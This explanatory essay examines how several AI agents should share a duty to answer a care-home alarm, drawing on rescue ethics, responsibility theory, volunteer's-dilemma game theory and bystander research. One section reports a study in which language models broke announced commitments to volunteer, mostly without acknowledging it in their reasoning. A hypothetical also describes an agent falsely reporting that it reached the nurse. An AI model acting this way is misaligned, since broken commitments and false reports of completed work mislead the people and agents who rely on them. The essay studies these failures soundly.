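Halog's argument is convincing for shipping as a whole, because if every owner built ships that could not rescue anyone, every master would have an excuse and no one would come. It is less clear that every unmanned ship needs a full set of equipment when a rescue service can requisition a crewed ship nearby. Halog accepts that a ship several days away need not go if others are much closer, though that might change if it were the only one available. Similarly, the owner of a standby agent in the care home can reasonably expect it to be idle nearly all the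 time, but if the owner lets the agent's access to the nurse's phone line lapse, the home has one fewer backup than it appears to have.

### Taking up the slack

Philosophers disagree about whether, and how far, a person must "take up the slack" when others fail to do their part. *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue* (Bauhn, 2011) describes a child drowning in a pond while a lifeguard, the child's parents and an unrelated passer-by look on. The lifeguard and the parents have the first duty because of their special relationship to the child. If they cannot or will not act, the passer-by acquires what Bauhn calls a duty of necessity. This duty is very close to a standby duty, and the lifeguard resembles a designated agent.

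Liam Murphy holds that we must do our fair share of a rescue, which may be a great deal, but that nobody can require us to do other people's shares too. Bauhn holds instead that you must save extra people if you would lose little by doing so, however many others have failed to do their share. For Bauhn, only your own losses can limit the duty, and they must be total and permanent, such as losing your sight, rather than a few days of impaired hearing.

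Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, groups David Miller and L. J. Cohen with Murphy because all three think it unfair for a principle to require conscientious people to make up for the negligent. Finley agrees that the extra work is unfair but blames the people who created it. Suppose two children are drowning and two swimmers could easily save one each. One swimmer does nothing, and the other barely manages to save both. The idle swimmer has wronged a child by ignoring the duty to rescue, and has also wronged the other swimmer by leaving them twice the work.

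Joe Horton, as Finley reports, thinks that the objection to doing more than one's share grows stronger the more of other people's shares one has to take on, and can eventually outweigh the duty. Anja Karnein thinks that the unfairness counts against the defaulters, for example when we decide what compensation they owe, and not against the duty at all. Karnein's view seems better for emergencies, because the person in the water has done nothing to deserve a smaller claim to help.

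Cohen worries about incentives. If everyone knows that conscientious people must make up for those who do nothing, a person tempted to do nothing can expect the same outcome either way. Finley replies that predicting that others will help does not reduce what you owe, but concedes that this may not answer the worry if the worry is only about psychology. Owners of AI agents could face the same temptation, since an owner could save a little money by setting an agent never to call, knowing that nine others will.

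When one helper is enough, there is hardly any work to divide, because a single call can't be split among ten agents. Finley attributes to Murphy the view that we never have to do more than we would if everyone complied. If everyone complied with a rule naming one agent, the other nine would have no calls to make. On a literal reading, this limit would let them ignore the alarm even after the named agent had failed, which can't be right. A defender of the limit could reply that standing by is part of each agent's share, but then an agent that steps in is doing its own share and can't complain that it is doing another's.

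The dispute matters more for deciding who owes compensation. If one owner's agent repeatedly has to cover for another's, the first owner has a complaint, and Karnein's idea of compensation seems a sensible remedy. On Finley's account, the complaint also requires a blameworthy failure. An agent that crashes through nobody's fault has not treated the others unfairly, but one of them still has to make the call.

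### Who is to blame if nobody calls?

Courts in common-law countries have traditionally refused to recognise a general duty to rescue. One reason listed in *Duty to Aid the Endangered Act* is that it is hard to decide who in a crowd should be liable. Finley's answer is that each person who could have saved the victim and culpably did nothing has wronged the victim, so the amount of wrongdoing can grow without limit as the crowd grows.

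Naumov and Tao's *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. A responsibility gap exists when no agent is responsible for an outcome. Another of their papers, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), studies diffusion, the kind of overlapping blame that the two polluting factories shared.

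Applying these definitions to two agents, A and B, gives different answers for neglect and for the wider failure to make exactly one call.

| What went wrong | A and B choose at the same moment | B chooses after seeing A's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody called | A and B are both responsible (diffusion) | A and B are both responsible (diffusion) |
| The number of calls was not exactly one | Neither is responsible (gap) | Only B is responsible |

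If nobody called, both agents are responsible, whoever chose first, because each could have guaranteed help by calling. Guaranteeing exactly one call is harder. If the agents choose at the same time, neither can guarantee it, because the other might make the same choice. If B chooses second, B can always guarantee it by doing the opposite of A.

B is then what Naumov and Tao call a dictator, an agent who can bring about either outcome no matter what anyone else does. In an elected dictatorship, however events unfold, some agent gets this power at some point, though not necessarily the same one each time. Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. They also prove that a procedure in which agents take turns can avoid diffusion only if it is an elected dictatorship, and that with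 two agents, one of them must have the power from the start.

An elected dictatorship does not always prevent diffusion of responsibility. In Naumov and Tao's example, the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Congress could have decided the outcome throughout, so it is a dictator in their sense. But the President could have signed the bill, so both are responsible for its failure.

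Delegation does not remove responsibility either. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean who could decide a matter alone hands it to a three-member committee that votes by secret ballot. No single member controls the result, so only the dean is responsible for it. By the same reasoning, a care home that could have ensured a call on its own remains responsible if it leaves the matter to ten agents and none of them calls. The agents' owners may also be to blame. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* suggests that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

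Giving the whole decision to one agent makes blame easier to assign, but it removes the backups. If the care home cut nine of the ten agents off from the phone line, the tenth alone would determine whether the nurse got a call, so it alone would be responsible. If the home instead names one agent and leaves the other nine connected, any of them could still call, so by the formal definition all ten are still responsible when nobody does. Naumov and Tao did not study anyone's behaviour, so their theorems don't establish that agents help less when responsibility overlaps.

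The definition also requires more than ordinary blame does. Suppose the ten agents take turns, each seeing what the earlier ones did, and the first two both call. The second agent plainly should have held back, but under the definition nobody is responsible for the duplicate. Holding back would not have guaranteed exactly one call, because any of the eight remaining agents might still have called.

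In other cases the definition is too harsh. Suppose the designated agent falsely reports that it has reached the nurse, and a standby agent checks with the phone system, which wrongly confirms the call. The standby agent could have called anyway, so under the definition it is just as responsible as the designated agent for the resident's getting no help. But unlike an agent that never checked, it kept watch as its standby duty required and had good reason to believe that help had come.

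## Why can willing helpers leave nobody helped, or all help at once?

Suppose the care home has no rule for choosing a caller, and the ten agents get the alarm at the same instant and cannot communicate. Each has to decide whether to call by guessing what the other nine will do. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this kind of situation as a game. If at least one player volunteers, every player gets a benefit, U. Each volunteer also loses an amount, K, which is smaller than U. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything.

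Diekmann pointed out that this game, unlike other social traps, has no choice that is best whatever the others do. An agent does better to call only if it expects no other agent to call. To apply the game to the alarm, assume for now that each agent values the resident's getting help at 10, loses 1 if it calls, and disregards the other agents' losses.

### How often each agent calls

One agent calling while nine hold back is an equilibrium, but symmetric agents cannot tell which of them should call. The usual prediction is therefore the equilibrium in which every agent calls with the same probability. Let n be the number of agents and q the probability that an agent holds back.

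A player that volunteers gets U − K for certain. A player that holds back gets U if at least one of the other n − 1 players volunteers, which has probability 1 − q^(n−1). The two options must be equally good, because otherwise every player would take the better one and nobody would choose at random. So

U − K = U × (1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = K/U, so q = (K/U)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that all n players hold back is q^n, or (K/U)^(n/(n−1)).

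In the alarm example, K/U is 0.1, so each of the ten agents holds back with probability 0.77 and calls with probability 0.23. The table compares this with smaller and larger groups and with a much higher stake. Percentages are rounded.

| Agents | Value of help (a call costs 1) | Each agent calls | Nobody calls | Exactly one calls | Two or more call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
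| 10 | 10 | 23% | 8% | 23% | 70% |
| 100 | 10 | 2% | 10% | 23% | 67% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 54% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 99.4% |

Neglect becomes more likely as the number of potential helpers grows. An agent will choose at random only if the chance that all the others hold back is exactly K/U, here 10%, however many others there are. Nobody calls if this agent also holds back, which it does with probability q, so the probability of neglect is 10% multiplied by q. In a pair, q is 0.1 and neglect happens 1% of the time. As the group grows, q approaches 1 and the probability of neglect approaches 10%.

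In the alarm example, swarming is much more common than nobody helping, and a higher stake makes it even more common. If help is worth 1,000 instead of 10, ten agents leave the resident without help only about once in 2,150 alarms, but they almost always make at least two calls and average more than five. The larger group is still more dangerous for the resident, because two agents would both hold back only once in a million alarms.

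Diekmann also noted that players do very badly in this equilibrium. Each agent's expected payoff is 9, the same as it would get by always calling, so it gains nothing from having the other nine there. If the ten had settled on one caller, that agent would get 9 and the rest would get 10.

### Agents that want only the best total

These failures can happen even if no agent is trying to spare itself the cost of calling. Suppose all ten agents want to maximize the benefit to the resident, counted once, minus the total cost of all their calls. If they still cannot communicate and nothing distinguishes them, the best they can do by acting independently is to all call with the same probability.

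Call the benefit B. Help comes unless all n agents hold back, and on average n(1 − q) agents call, so the expected total is

B × (1 − q^n) − K × n(1 − q)

As q, each agent's chance of holding back, rises, the agents save on calls at a rate of nK and lose expected benefit from help at a rate of nBq^(n−1). The total is highest when the two rates are equal, at q^(n−1) = K/B. This is Diekmann's equation with B in place of U.

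The equation is the same for selfish and well-meaning agents because a call helps only if nobody else calls, and both weigh the chance of that against the burden of making one call. So ten perfectly well-meaning agents, following the best rule available to them, still leave the resident without help 8% of the time and make two or more calls 70% of the time.

The expected total is 6.97, compared with 9 if a designated agent makes the only call. Two agents following their own best rule would get 8.1. A single agent with nobody to rely on would call and get 9, so adding nine willing helpers lowers the total by about two units, at least if agents never break down. The ten could reduce neglect by calling more often, but they would lose more than they gained. If each called half the time, the resident would go without help in only 0.1% of cases, but the nurse would take five calls on average and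 the total would fall to about 5.

When the helpers themselves benefit, good will does make it less likely that nobody helps, but it also makes it more likely that several help at once. Suppose ten players would each gain 10 from one volunteer's effort. Players who care about everyone's gains count the benefit as 100, not 10, so each volunteers with probability 0.4 instead of 0.23. The chance that nobody volunteers falls from 8% to 0.6%, and the chance that two or more do rises from 70% to 95%.

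All these figures assume that the agents' random choices are independent, but the choices of copies of one model may not be. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, copies with the same identifier usually all made the same choice. If ten agents each call with probability 0.23 but always choose alike, nobody calls 77% of the time and all ten call the rest of the time. With the assumed values, the total is zero in both cases.

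### Do larger groups of people fail more often?

The equilibrium predicts that in a larger group, each person volunteers less often and the group more often ends up with no volunteer. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested both predictions with paid subjects in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12, who played the game 20 times. Everyone in a group earned $1 if somebody volunteered and $0.20 if nobody did, and volunteering cost $0.20. Having a volunteer was worth an extra $0.80 to each person, so the ratio of cost to benefit, K/U, was 0.25.

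Individuals did volunteer less often in larger groups. But groups with no volunteer became rarer as group size increased, the opposite of the prediction.

Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model called quantal response equilibrium. Players sometimes choose the worse option, though less often when it is much worse, and they allow for each other's mistakes. These mistakes pull the volunteering rate towards 50%, which lowers it in a pair, where the ordinary equilibrium rate is 75%, and raises it in a group of twelve, where that rate is 12%. A modest rise in each player's rate makes it far less likely that all twelve hold back.

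*Application*, a chapter of an online textbook, refits this model to the experimental data and gets almost the same estimates. The table compares the fitted rates with those of the ordinary equilibrium. The chances that nobody volunteers follow from the individual rates.

| Group size | Each volunteers (equilibrium) | Each volunteers (fitted) | Nobody volunteers (equilibrium) | Nobody volunteers (fitted) |
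|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

The improvement comes with more duplication. In the fitted model, a group of twelve has 2.4 volunteers on average, compared with 1.4 in the ordinary equilibrium.

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested much larger groups. Subjects in Amsterdam and Valencia played once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100, for a benefit of €10 each. When volunteering cost €5, 31% volunteered in groups of three, close to the equilibrium prediction of 29%. In the group of 103, 21% volunteered, although the equilibrium rate was below 1%. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer. Raising the cost to €8 reduced the success rate from 67% to 41% in groups of three, but did not significantly change volunteering in larger groups. The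 two largest sizes had only one group at each cost, so the evidence there is much better for individual choices than for how often such groups succeed.

About 22 people volunteered in the group of 103, where one would have been enough. The group still earned 90% of what it could have earned with a single volunteer, because all 103 members received €10 and only the 22 paid. The care home would do much worse with 22 callers, because its one resident gains 10 units from help and 22 calls at one unit each would bring the total to −12.

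Another explanation for the success of large groups, from Guha's *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (2020), is that people dislike relying on odds they don't know. In Guha's model, small groups may fail more often as they grow, but large groups are certain to get a volunteer because some members always volunteer while others never do. Goeree and colleagues likewise found that individuals differed a great deal, more than their basic model could explain. They tried adding a "warm glow" that some people get from volunteering and a dislike of being one of several volunteers.

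Large groups of people avoid neglect partly because they don't all calculate precisely and in the same way, whether from mistakes, caution or differences in character. Ten copies of a model that each followed the equilibrium exactly would lack this protection. However, the subjects were playing for small sums under rules they knew, so we can't infer from the results how people behave in a real emergency.

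### When helping is easier for one of them

Differences between helpers don't always lead the best-suited one to act. Healy and Pate (2009), in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, repeat Diekmann's example of three bystanders who see someone drowning, only one of whom can swim. The swimmer should go in, but Diekmann and Jeroen Weesie both showed in 1993 that if everyone chooses at random in equilibrium, the people who can't swim are more likely than the swimmer to attempt the rescue.

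In a two-agent version of the alarm, one agent can text the nurse at a cost of 0.5, and the other can only phone, at a cost of 1. In equilibrium, each agent must be indifferent between acting and holding back. The agent that has to phone is indifferent when the other holds back with probability 1/10, so the agent that can text acts 90% of the time. The agent that can text is indifferent when the other holds back with probability 0.5/10, so the agent that has to phone acts 95% of the time. Each agent's probability of acting depends on the other's cost because it has to keep the other indifferent.

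In an experiment by Healy and Pate, players volunteered much more often when their costs were low. The 144 students played for the same benefits as in the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, in groups of two or six, over 24 rounds with changing partners. Volunteering cost each player either $0.20 or $0.60 in a given round, and in half the conditions players knew which costs the others had drawn. If two players with different costs both chose at random in equilibrium, the low-cost player would volunteer 25% of the time and the high-cost player 75%. In fact, low-cost players volunteered 92% of the time and high-cost players 16%.

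These players had come close to a different equilibrium, in which the person with the lower cost volunteers and the other relies on it. Agents that want the best total would also choose this equilibrium if they knew the costs. But people don't reliably find it. Diekmann had conjectured that they would be more likely to do so when it was also "risk dominant", which roughly means the safer choice for players unsure of one another. In *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues re-examined this conjecture in theory and in the laboratory, and found that it does not always hold.

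Knowing players' costs is also less useful in bigger groups, because several people may have the same low cost. In groups of six, low-cost players who knew that at least one other player had a high cost volunteered only 53% of the time. Players volunteered in about 46% of all decisions when they knew only the range of possible costs and in 37.5% when they knew the actual costs, but this difference was only marginally significant. According to Healy and Pate, Weesie had predicted that uncertainty about costs could increase volunteering in groups of more than two.

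### When helpers can wait

In Diekmann's game, everyone chooses once, at the same time, but in real emergencies people can usually wait briefly to see whether someone else acts. If each agent can immediately see when another has called, waiting prevents duplicate calls but also delays help for the resident.

Suppose the resident loses 1 unit for every minute without help, there is no deadline, and an agent loses 1 unit by calling, which it would still like to avoid. If all ten agents wait for random times in equilibrium, each must be indifferent between calling now and waiting a moment longer. Waiting loses 1 unit a minute, but it saves 1 unit if another agent calls first. The other nine must therefore call at a combined average rate of one a minute. Each agent then calls at a rate of 1/9 a minute, the ten together call at 10/9 a minute, and the nurse gets the first call after 54 seconds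 on average. With two agents, the average delay would be 30 seconds. So a larger group again serves the resident worse, this time through delay. Agents that didn't mind making the call would need only enough delay to see one another's calls.

Differences in cost can shorten the wait. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) studies players who all value the result equally but know only their own costs. In the equilibrium it describes, players with higher costs wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost acts first. Nobody needs to know or announce who that is, but the group loses time waiting for that player to act.

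Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, assumed instead that everyone knows everyone's costs and benefits. If the game can go on for ever, this knowledge doesn't determine who acts, because for each player there is an equilibrium in which that player volunteers immediately and the rest wait. But if the benefits end at a fixed time, reasoning backwards from the end almost always leaves just one outcome, in which a particular player acts at once. Other things being equal, this is the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatient one, or the one who will enjoy the benefits longest.

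The earlier example, in which the first agent can text for 0.5 and the second must phone for 1, shows why. Suppose help is worth 1 unit for each minute of waiting it spares the resident, and the day staff will arrive in ten minutes anyway. After nine minutes, phoning is no longer worthwhile. Texting remains worthwhile for another half minute, so the first agent, knowing that no phone call will come, would text at that point. Just before the nine minutes are up, the second agent would therefore do better to wait a few seconds for the text than to phone. The first agent knows this, so it would text slightly earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier moment, back to the start, so the first agent texts immediately.

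The argument requires common knowledge of the costs, the deadline and everyone's willingness to reason through many steps. It also fails when two players are tied for first place, as ten symmetric agents all are.

Deadlines worked less well with real groups. Kopányi-Peuker reports an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all of them. About 84% of the groups got a volunteer, more than the random equilibrium predicts, but in roughly two thirds of those groups the volunteer came forward only at the last moment. In another experiment that Kopányi-Peuker describes, Otsubo and Rapoport found that people in groups of nine volunteered earlier than the theory predicted. Morath (2011) treats the time limit as an important way to make a waiting game more or less efficient. In the care home, the limit would have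 to be short, since agents that delayed until the last moment would leave the resident waiting the whole time.

Some people don't want to wait for someone else to help. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to every member of a group except one. Any of the others could offer to give up a fixed sum, $1 in some sessions and $4 in others. The person without money would then receive $9 or $6, the same amount as the volunteer had left. The others had 30 seconds to volunteer, and only the first to do so paid. They couldn't see whether anyone else had volunteered, so each person's choice showed when that person was willing to act.

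Between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible moment, depending on the cost and on whether the experimenters would name the donor publicly. Bergstrom and colleagues call these people "let-me-do-it" types, since they apparently prefer doing the good deed themselves to having someone else do it. Others were willing to help only as a last resort. When there was only one potential donor, 17% to 21% refused to give up $1, and 40% to 42% refused to give up $4.

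Large groups can avoid neglect because they are likely to include an eager volunteer. If 15% of people are eager, a random group of 30 has less than a 1% chance of containing none. But eager volunteers can cause harm when duplicate help is harmful, as with the nurse, because a group of 100 would contain about 15 of them and all would call at once. AI agents may also lack this mix of eager and reluctant helpers. Copies of one model with similar instructions could well be all eager or all reluctant, and then a larger group would be no more likely to include an eager helper.

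### Language models that know what the others have promised

Communication seems an obvious way out of the dilemma if agents do what they announce. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on the volunteer's dilemma and five other games. In its version of the dilemma, a volunteer gets $0. A player who holds back gets $1 if somebody else volunteers and loses $5 if nobody does, so K/U is 1/6.

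Shi and colleagues tested the models one at a time instead of having them play one another. They told each model what it had supposedly announced and how many of the other players had announced that they would volunteer. The model then chose in private, with instructions to maximise its own payout. Shi and colleagues asked each model five times about every combination of announcements and took its most common answer as its choice.

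If the others keep their word, a model does best to volunteer only when nobody else has promised to. In a group of five, there are ten combinations of the model's own promise and the number of others who have promised to volunteer, and in five of them the model would gain by breaking its word. In one, nobody has promised to volunteer, so the model should step in. In the other four, both the model and at least one other have promised to, so the model can drop out.

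Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, made all five of these profitable switches. GPT-5 made four, GPT-5-nano made three, and two Qwen models made two and one. Keeping one's word was sometimes irresponsible. The larger Qwen model kept every announcement in groups of three and four, so it held back even when nobody else had promised to volunteer. GPT-5 missed one profitable switch in groups of three, four and five, but the published rates don't show which. It may have stayed out when nobody was going to help, or it may have prudently kept its promise when only one other player had made one.

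Shi and colleagues call a switch "win-win" if the model gains and the group is no worse off. In this game, that depends on the other players keeping their promises. Suppose two copies of a model have both promised to call the nurse, and each sees the other's promise. Each may conclude that its own call is unnecessary, and then neither calls. If instead all ten agents have announced that they will hold back, each may conclude that it must step in, and the nurse gets ten calls. Both failures occur because every agent makes the switch that would be best if it were the only one switching. Only one model was choosing in each trial, so the study could not measure how often either failure would occur.

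The scoring would also have missed swarming, because it counts the group as successful whenever at least one player volunteers. Under the paper's definitions, a "sabotaging" switch can be a model abandoning the only promise of help or volunteering when others already have. The reported rates combine these opposite mistakes.

The results also do not show whether models help less in larger groups. The average rate of broken announcements across the nine models in this game stayed between 35% and 41% in groups of three to ten, with no clear trend. But group size matters in Diekmann's game because players have to guess what the others will do. Here the models knew what the others had promised, and the best reply to a given set of promises does not depend on group size.

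Shi and colleagues argue that models willing to break promises assigned to them would probably also break promises they made themselves. That is plausible but untested, and a model told to protect a resident might behave differently from one told to maximise its payout. Still, the results give other agents a reason not to assume that an announcement releases them from their duty. Across the six games, most of the models usually broke their word without acknowledging it in their written reasoning, so an agent reading that reasoning would often get no warning.

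Other experiments show models helping when they have no reason to. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests language models in a related game, in which players make individual contributions to avoid a collective loss. Two of the models kept contributing after the outcome was settled. When scripted partners ensured that any contribution would be a loss, none of the models took the best option, which was to contribute nothing. Unlike in the alarm example, one contribution may not be enough in this game, but an agent with the same habit might keep calling the nurse after another agent had got through.

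## What have studies of human bystanders found?

Bystanders in a real emergency, unlike players in a volunteer's dilemma, may not know what is at stake or that one volunteer is enough, and they have little time to find out. Psychologists began studying bystanders closely after Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in March 1964. Two weeks later, The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched the attack for more than half an hour without calling the police.

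Most of that story was wrong. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) found no evidence in the archives that there were 38 witnesses, that they observed the murder, or that they did nothing. According to The Psychologist, one witness shouted at the attacker, and the killing took place inside a building where none of the witnesses at the trial could see it. In a book excerpt in Behavioral Scientist, the psychologist Steven Pinker writes that the newspaper later reduced its count to six witnesses, each of whom saw or heard only part of the attack. Some of them took the screams for a quarrel. Two people called the police, and a neighbour held Genovese until the ambulance came. The story still prompted experiments, and their results don't depend on whether it was true.

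### The seizure experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put each subject, a New York University student, alone in a room with headphones and a microphone. The students thought they were discussing the problems of college life over an intercom that let only one person speak at a time, but all the other voices were recordings. In one recording, a man mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help.

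Subjects believed either that they alone had heard the fit or that one or four other students had heard it too. They could not find out what the others were doing. To get help, a subject only had to leave the room and tell an assistant at the end of the corridor. This is much like calling the nurse, because anyone can do it and one report is enough.

Of the subjects who thought they were alone, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, about two minutes after the fit began. The share was 62% among those who thought one other person was listening and 31% among those who thought four others were.

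These rates are for individuals, but the victim needs only one person in the group to help. If each of n bystanders helps with probability P, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. Darley and Latané used this formula to work out how hypothetical groups would have done. The last two columns of the table apply it to the rates at the end of the fit.

| People who hear the fit | Each reports it before it ends | Average time to respond | At least one reports it | Two or more report it |
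|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% | n/a |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% | 38% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% | 49% |

Each person was much less likely to help in a larger group, but the victim's chance of getting help within two minutes hardly changed. The larger group did delay help. After 45 seconds, the chance that someone had gone for help was about even with a lone bystander and zero with a group of five.

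Larger groups would also have produced duplicate reports. When the experiment stopped at six minutes, every subject who believed they were the only listener had reported the fit, as had 62% of those who thought four others were listening. At that rate, a group of five would fail to report the fit less than 1% of the time, but the assistant would get about three reports on average. Using the values assumed for the alarm and ignoring the delay, three calls would be worth 7 units, compared with 9 for one call. The experiment is therefore better evidence of delay and swarming than of neglect, even though it made diffusion of responsibility famous.

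The calculation assumes independent decisions, which is fair for strangers in separate rooms but poor for copies of a model. The experiment was also small. The figure of 31% represents four of the 13 subjects who thought that four others were listening.

Subjects who hadn't reported the fit within three minutes never did. Yet many of them had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these subjects were still torn over whether to help when the experiment ended. Subjects in the larger groups remembered that other people were present but believed this hadn't affected what they did. If they were typical, asking potential helpers whether a crowd affects them won't reveal the effect.

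### Three reasons for holding back

Latané and Darley later described a series of steps that come before helping. According to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, a bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, and then decide that it is their responsibility to act. Other people can interfere with more than one of these steps.

Diffusion of responsibility makes bystanders less likely to take responsibility for helping. A lone bystander knows that any help must come from them, but in a group the duty and the possible blame seem to be shared, and somebody may already have gone for help. This effect depends on believing that other people know about the emergency and can respond, but it doesn't require seeing them. The seizure experiment isolated this mechanism well because the subjects could not observe one another.

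Bowdoin College describes an experiment in which Plötner and colleagues (2015) tested whether young children's helping depends on whether others present can help. An adult needed paper towels that were out of her reach. Children who were alone with her brought them about 95% of the time. They helped less when other children were free to help, but not when a barrier kept the other children from helping, so the presence of others did not by itself reduce helping.

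In the seizure experiment, the other bystander's qualifications made little difference, though the sample was too small to settle the point. Five women believed that the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. All five reported the fit before it ended, about as fast as women who had heard an ordinary student. Darley and Latané suggest that qualifications matter less when helping only means telling someone, since anybody can find the experimenter.

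An AI agent could hold back for the same reason without feeling anything. It would only need to judge that one of nine other agents would probably call. The same reasoning is behind the equilibrium prediction that individuals volunteer less in larger groups. A language model might also have learned the pattern from the human writing it trained on. Shared blame would affect an agent only if its training or its owner penalised it for neglect, and did so less when others had failed too.

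Other people's calm can interfere with an earlier step, interpreting the event. Read the Sequences' *Bystander Apathy* describes an experiment in which smoke came from under the door of a room where subjects were sitting. Of those who were alone, 75% left to report it. When three subjects sat together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. When a subject sat with two of the experimenters' confederates, who ignored the smoke, the subject reported it just 10% of the time.

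In the smoke experiment, the group did fail. If each of the three people had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, someone would have reported it about 98% of the time. Unlike in the seizure experiment, people in the same room could watch each other. Each person looks calm while trying to work out what is happening, and the others may take this as a sign that nothing is wrong. This mechanism depends on the situation being unclear and on people seeing how others react.

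AI agents could make this mistake too, if they can see each other's activity. Suppose an agent sees in the log that nine others have opened the resident's alarm and none has called. It might conclude that they checked the alarm and found it false, when they may all be waiting for one another. Even if all nine had checked, their agreement would be weak evidence if they were copies of one model and prone to the same errors. The care home could reduce the problem by recording separately which agents have only seen an alarm and which have investigated it and found no emergency.

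Fear of being judged can stop people from acting when they suspect an emergency. Subjects in the seizure experiment worried about overreacting and making fools of themselves, and about ruining the study by leaving the intercom. This fear requires an audience whose opinion the person cares about, and enough uncertainty that acting could prove embarrassing. It probably explains little of the difference between the small and large groups in that experiment, because the other students could not have seen the subject leave, and the subject would have faced the same experimenter whether four others were listening or none.

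An AI agent that feels no embarrassment may still become reluctant to call the nurse if its developer or owner penalises false alarms. But it would be just as reluctant if it were the only agent present. The number of other agents would affect its reluctance only if it expected a larger penalty for a false alarm in front of them, for instance because their owners could report the error.

### How often people in trouble get help

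Later research confirms that individuals help less when others are present, though the average effect is much smaller than in the seizure experiment. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that bystanders reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. One likely reason is that people recognise danger quickly, so other people's calm is less likely to mislead them.

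Laboratory experiments are a poor guide to how often victims go without help, because they usually involve very small groups and the other bystanders are often confederates told to do nothing. For *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched street-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated disagreements to serious violence. An average of 16 bystanders were present, and at least one intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, by calming or separating the people involved or by helping a victim.

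The likelihood of help did not differ significantly between the three cities, even though people in Cape Town feel much less safe. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.1. Philpot and colleagues point out that they did not test whether each person was less likely to help in a larger crowd. This can be true even when a larger crowd makes it more likely that somebody helps, as in the seizure experiment.

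The researchers counted a broad range of actions as helping, including calming gestures. But the recordings had no sound, so the researchers could not count people who told the fighters to stop or said they were calling the police. The cameras covered busy city centres, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

An average of 3.76 people intervened in each conflict. Separating two angry people may well take several others, so this average doesn't show that too many people helped. A street fight is conspicuous, and bystanders can see whether anyone has stepped in. An unanswered alarm may be much harder to interpret, and agents that respond to it may not be able to see each other.

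In a laboratory game in which people could wait before helping, Campos-Mercade (2020) found that each person helped immediately when alone, but later and less often in larger groups. Yet people in need got help sooner in larger groups and, as in the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, were more likely to get it at all. Both advantages of larger groups contradict what the volunteer's dilemma predicts.

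### Who knows, and who is asked

Diffusion of responsibility could be a calculation about what other people will do rather than a feeling that weakens as more people share it. Thomas and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* by varying what people knew about one another's knowledge.

*The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility* (Jarrett, 2016) describes three experiments with more than 2,000 participants. In groups of two or five, they imagined being market traders who earned $1 a day, which was paid in real money. Sometimes the market's manager needed one trader to fetch supplies, which would cost that trader half the day's earnings. If nobody went, the manager would fine everyone $1.

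In some cases a loudspeaker announced that the manager needed help, which made the need common knowledge. Traders then helped less in groups of five than in pairs, as in the classic experiments. Diekmann's equation also predicts less helping in the larger group, with 50% of people volunteering in a pair and 16% in a group of five.

In other cases, a messenger informed traders separately, and their actions depended on how much they knew about the other traders. The reasoning is easiest to follow with two agents, A and B, in the care home.

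- A believes that it alone knows about the alarm, so it calls.
- A knows that B has the alarm too, and that B thinks it is alone. B will call, so A holds back.
- A knows that B knows A has the alarm, but B doesn't realise that A knows this. B expects A to call and holds back, so A has to call.

Adding one more layer of knowledge reverses the answer again. The traders' choices alternated in the same way, and their rate of volunteering under common knowledge fell between the high and low rates. Group size made little or no difference when knowledge was private or had these intermediate layers.

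These results suggest that people calculate whether to help rather than act on a vague feeling, at least in a game with stated payoffs. They also suggest a way to get help by email. As Jarrett reports, Thomas and colleagues propose that senders could use visible and blind copies to control what each recipient knows about the others. This can easily go wrong when a task needs only one helper. If the care home sent the alarm privately to all ten agents and each believed it was the only recipient, the nurse would get ten calls. Sending it to just one agent would produce one call, but the other nine could not act as backups because they would not know about the emergency.

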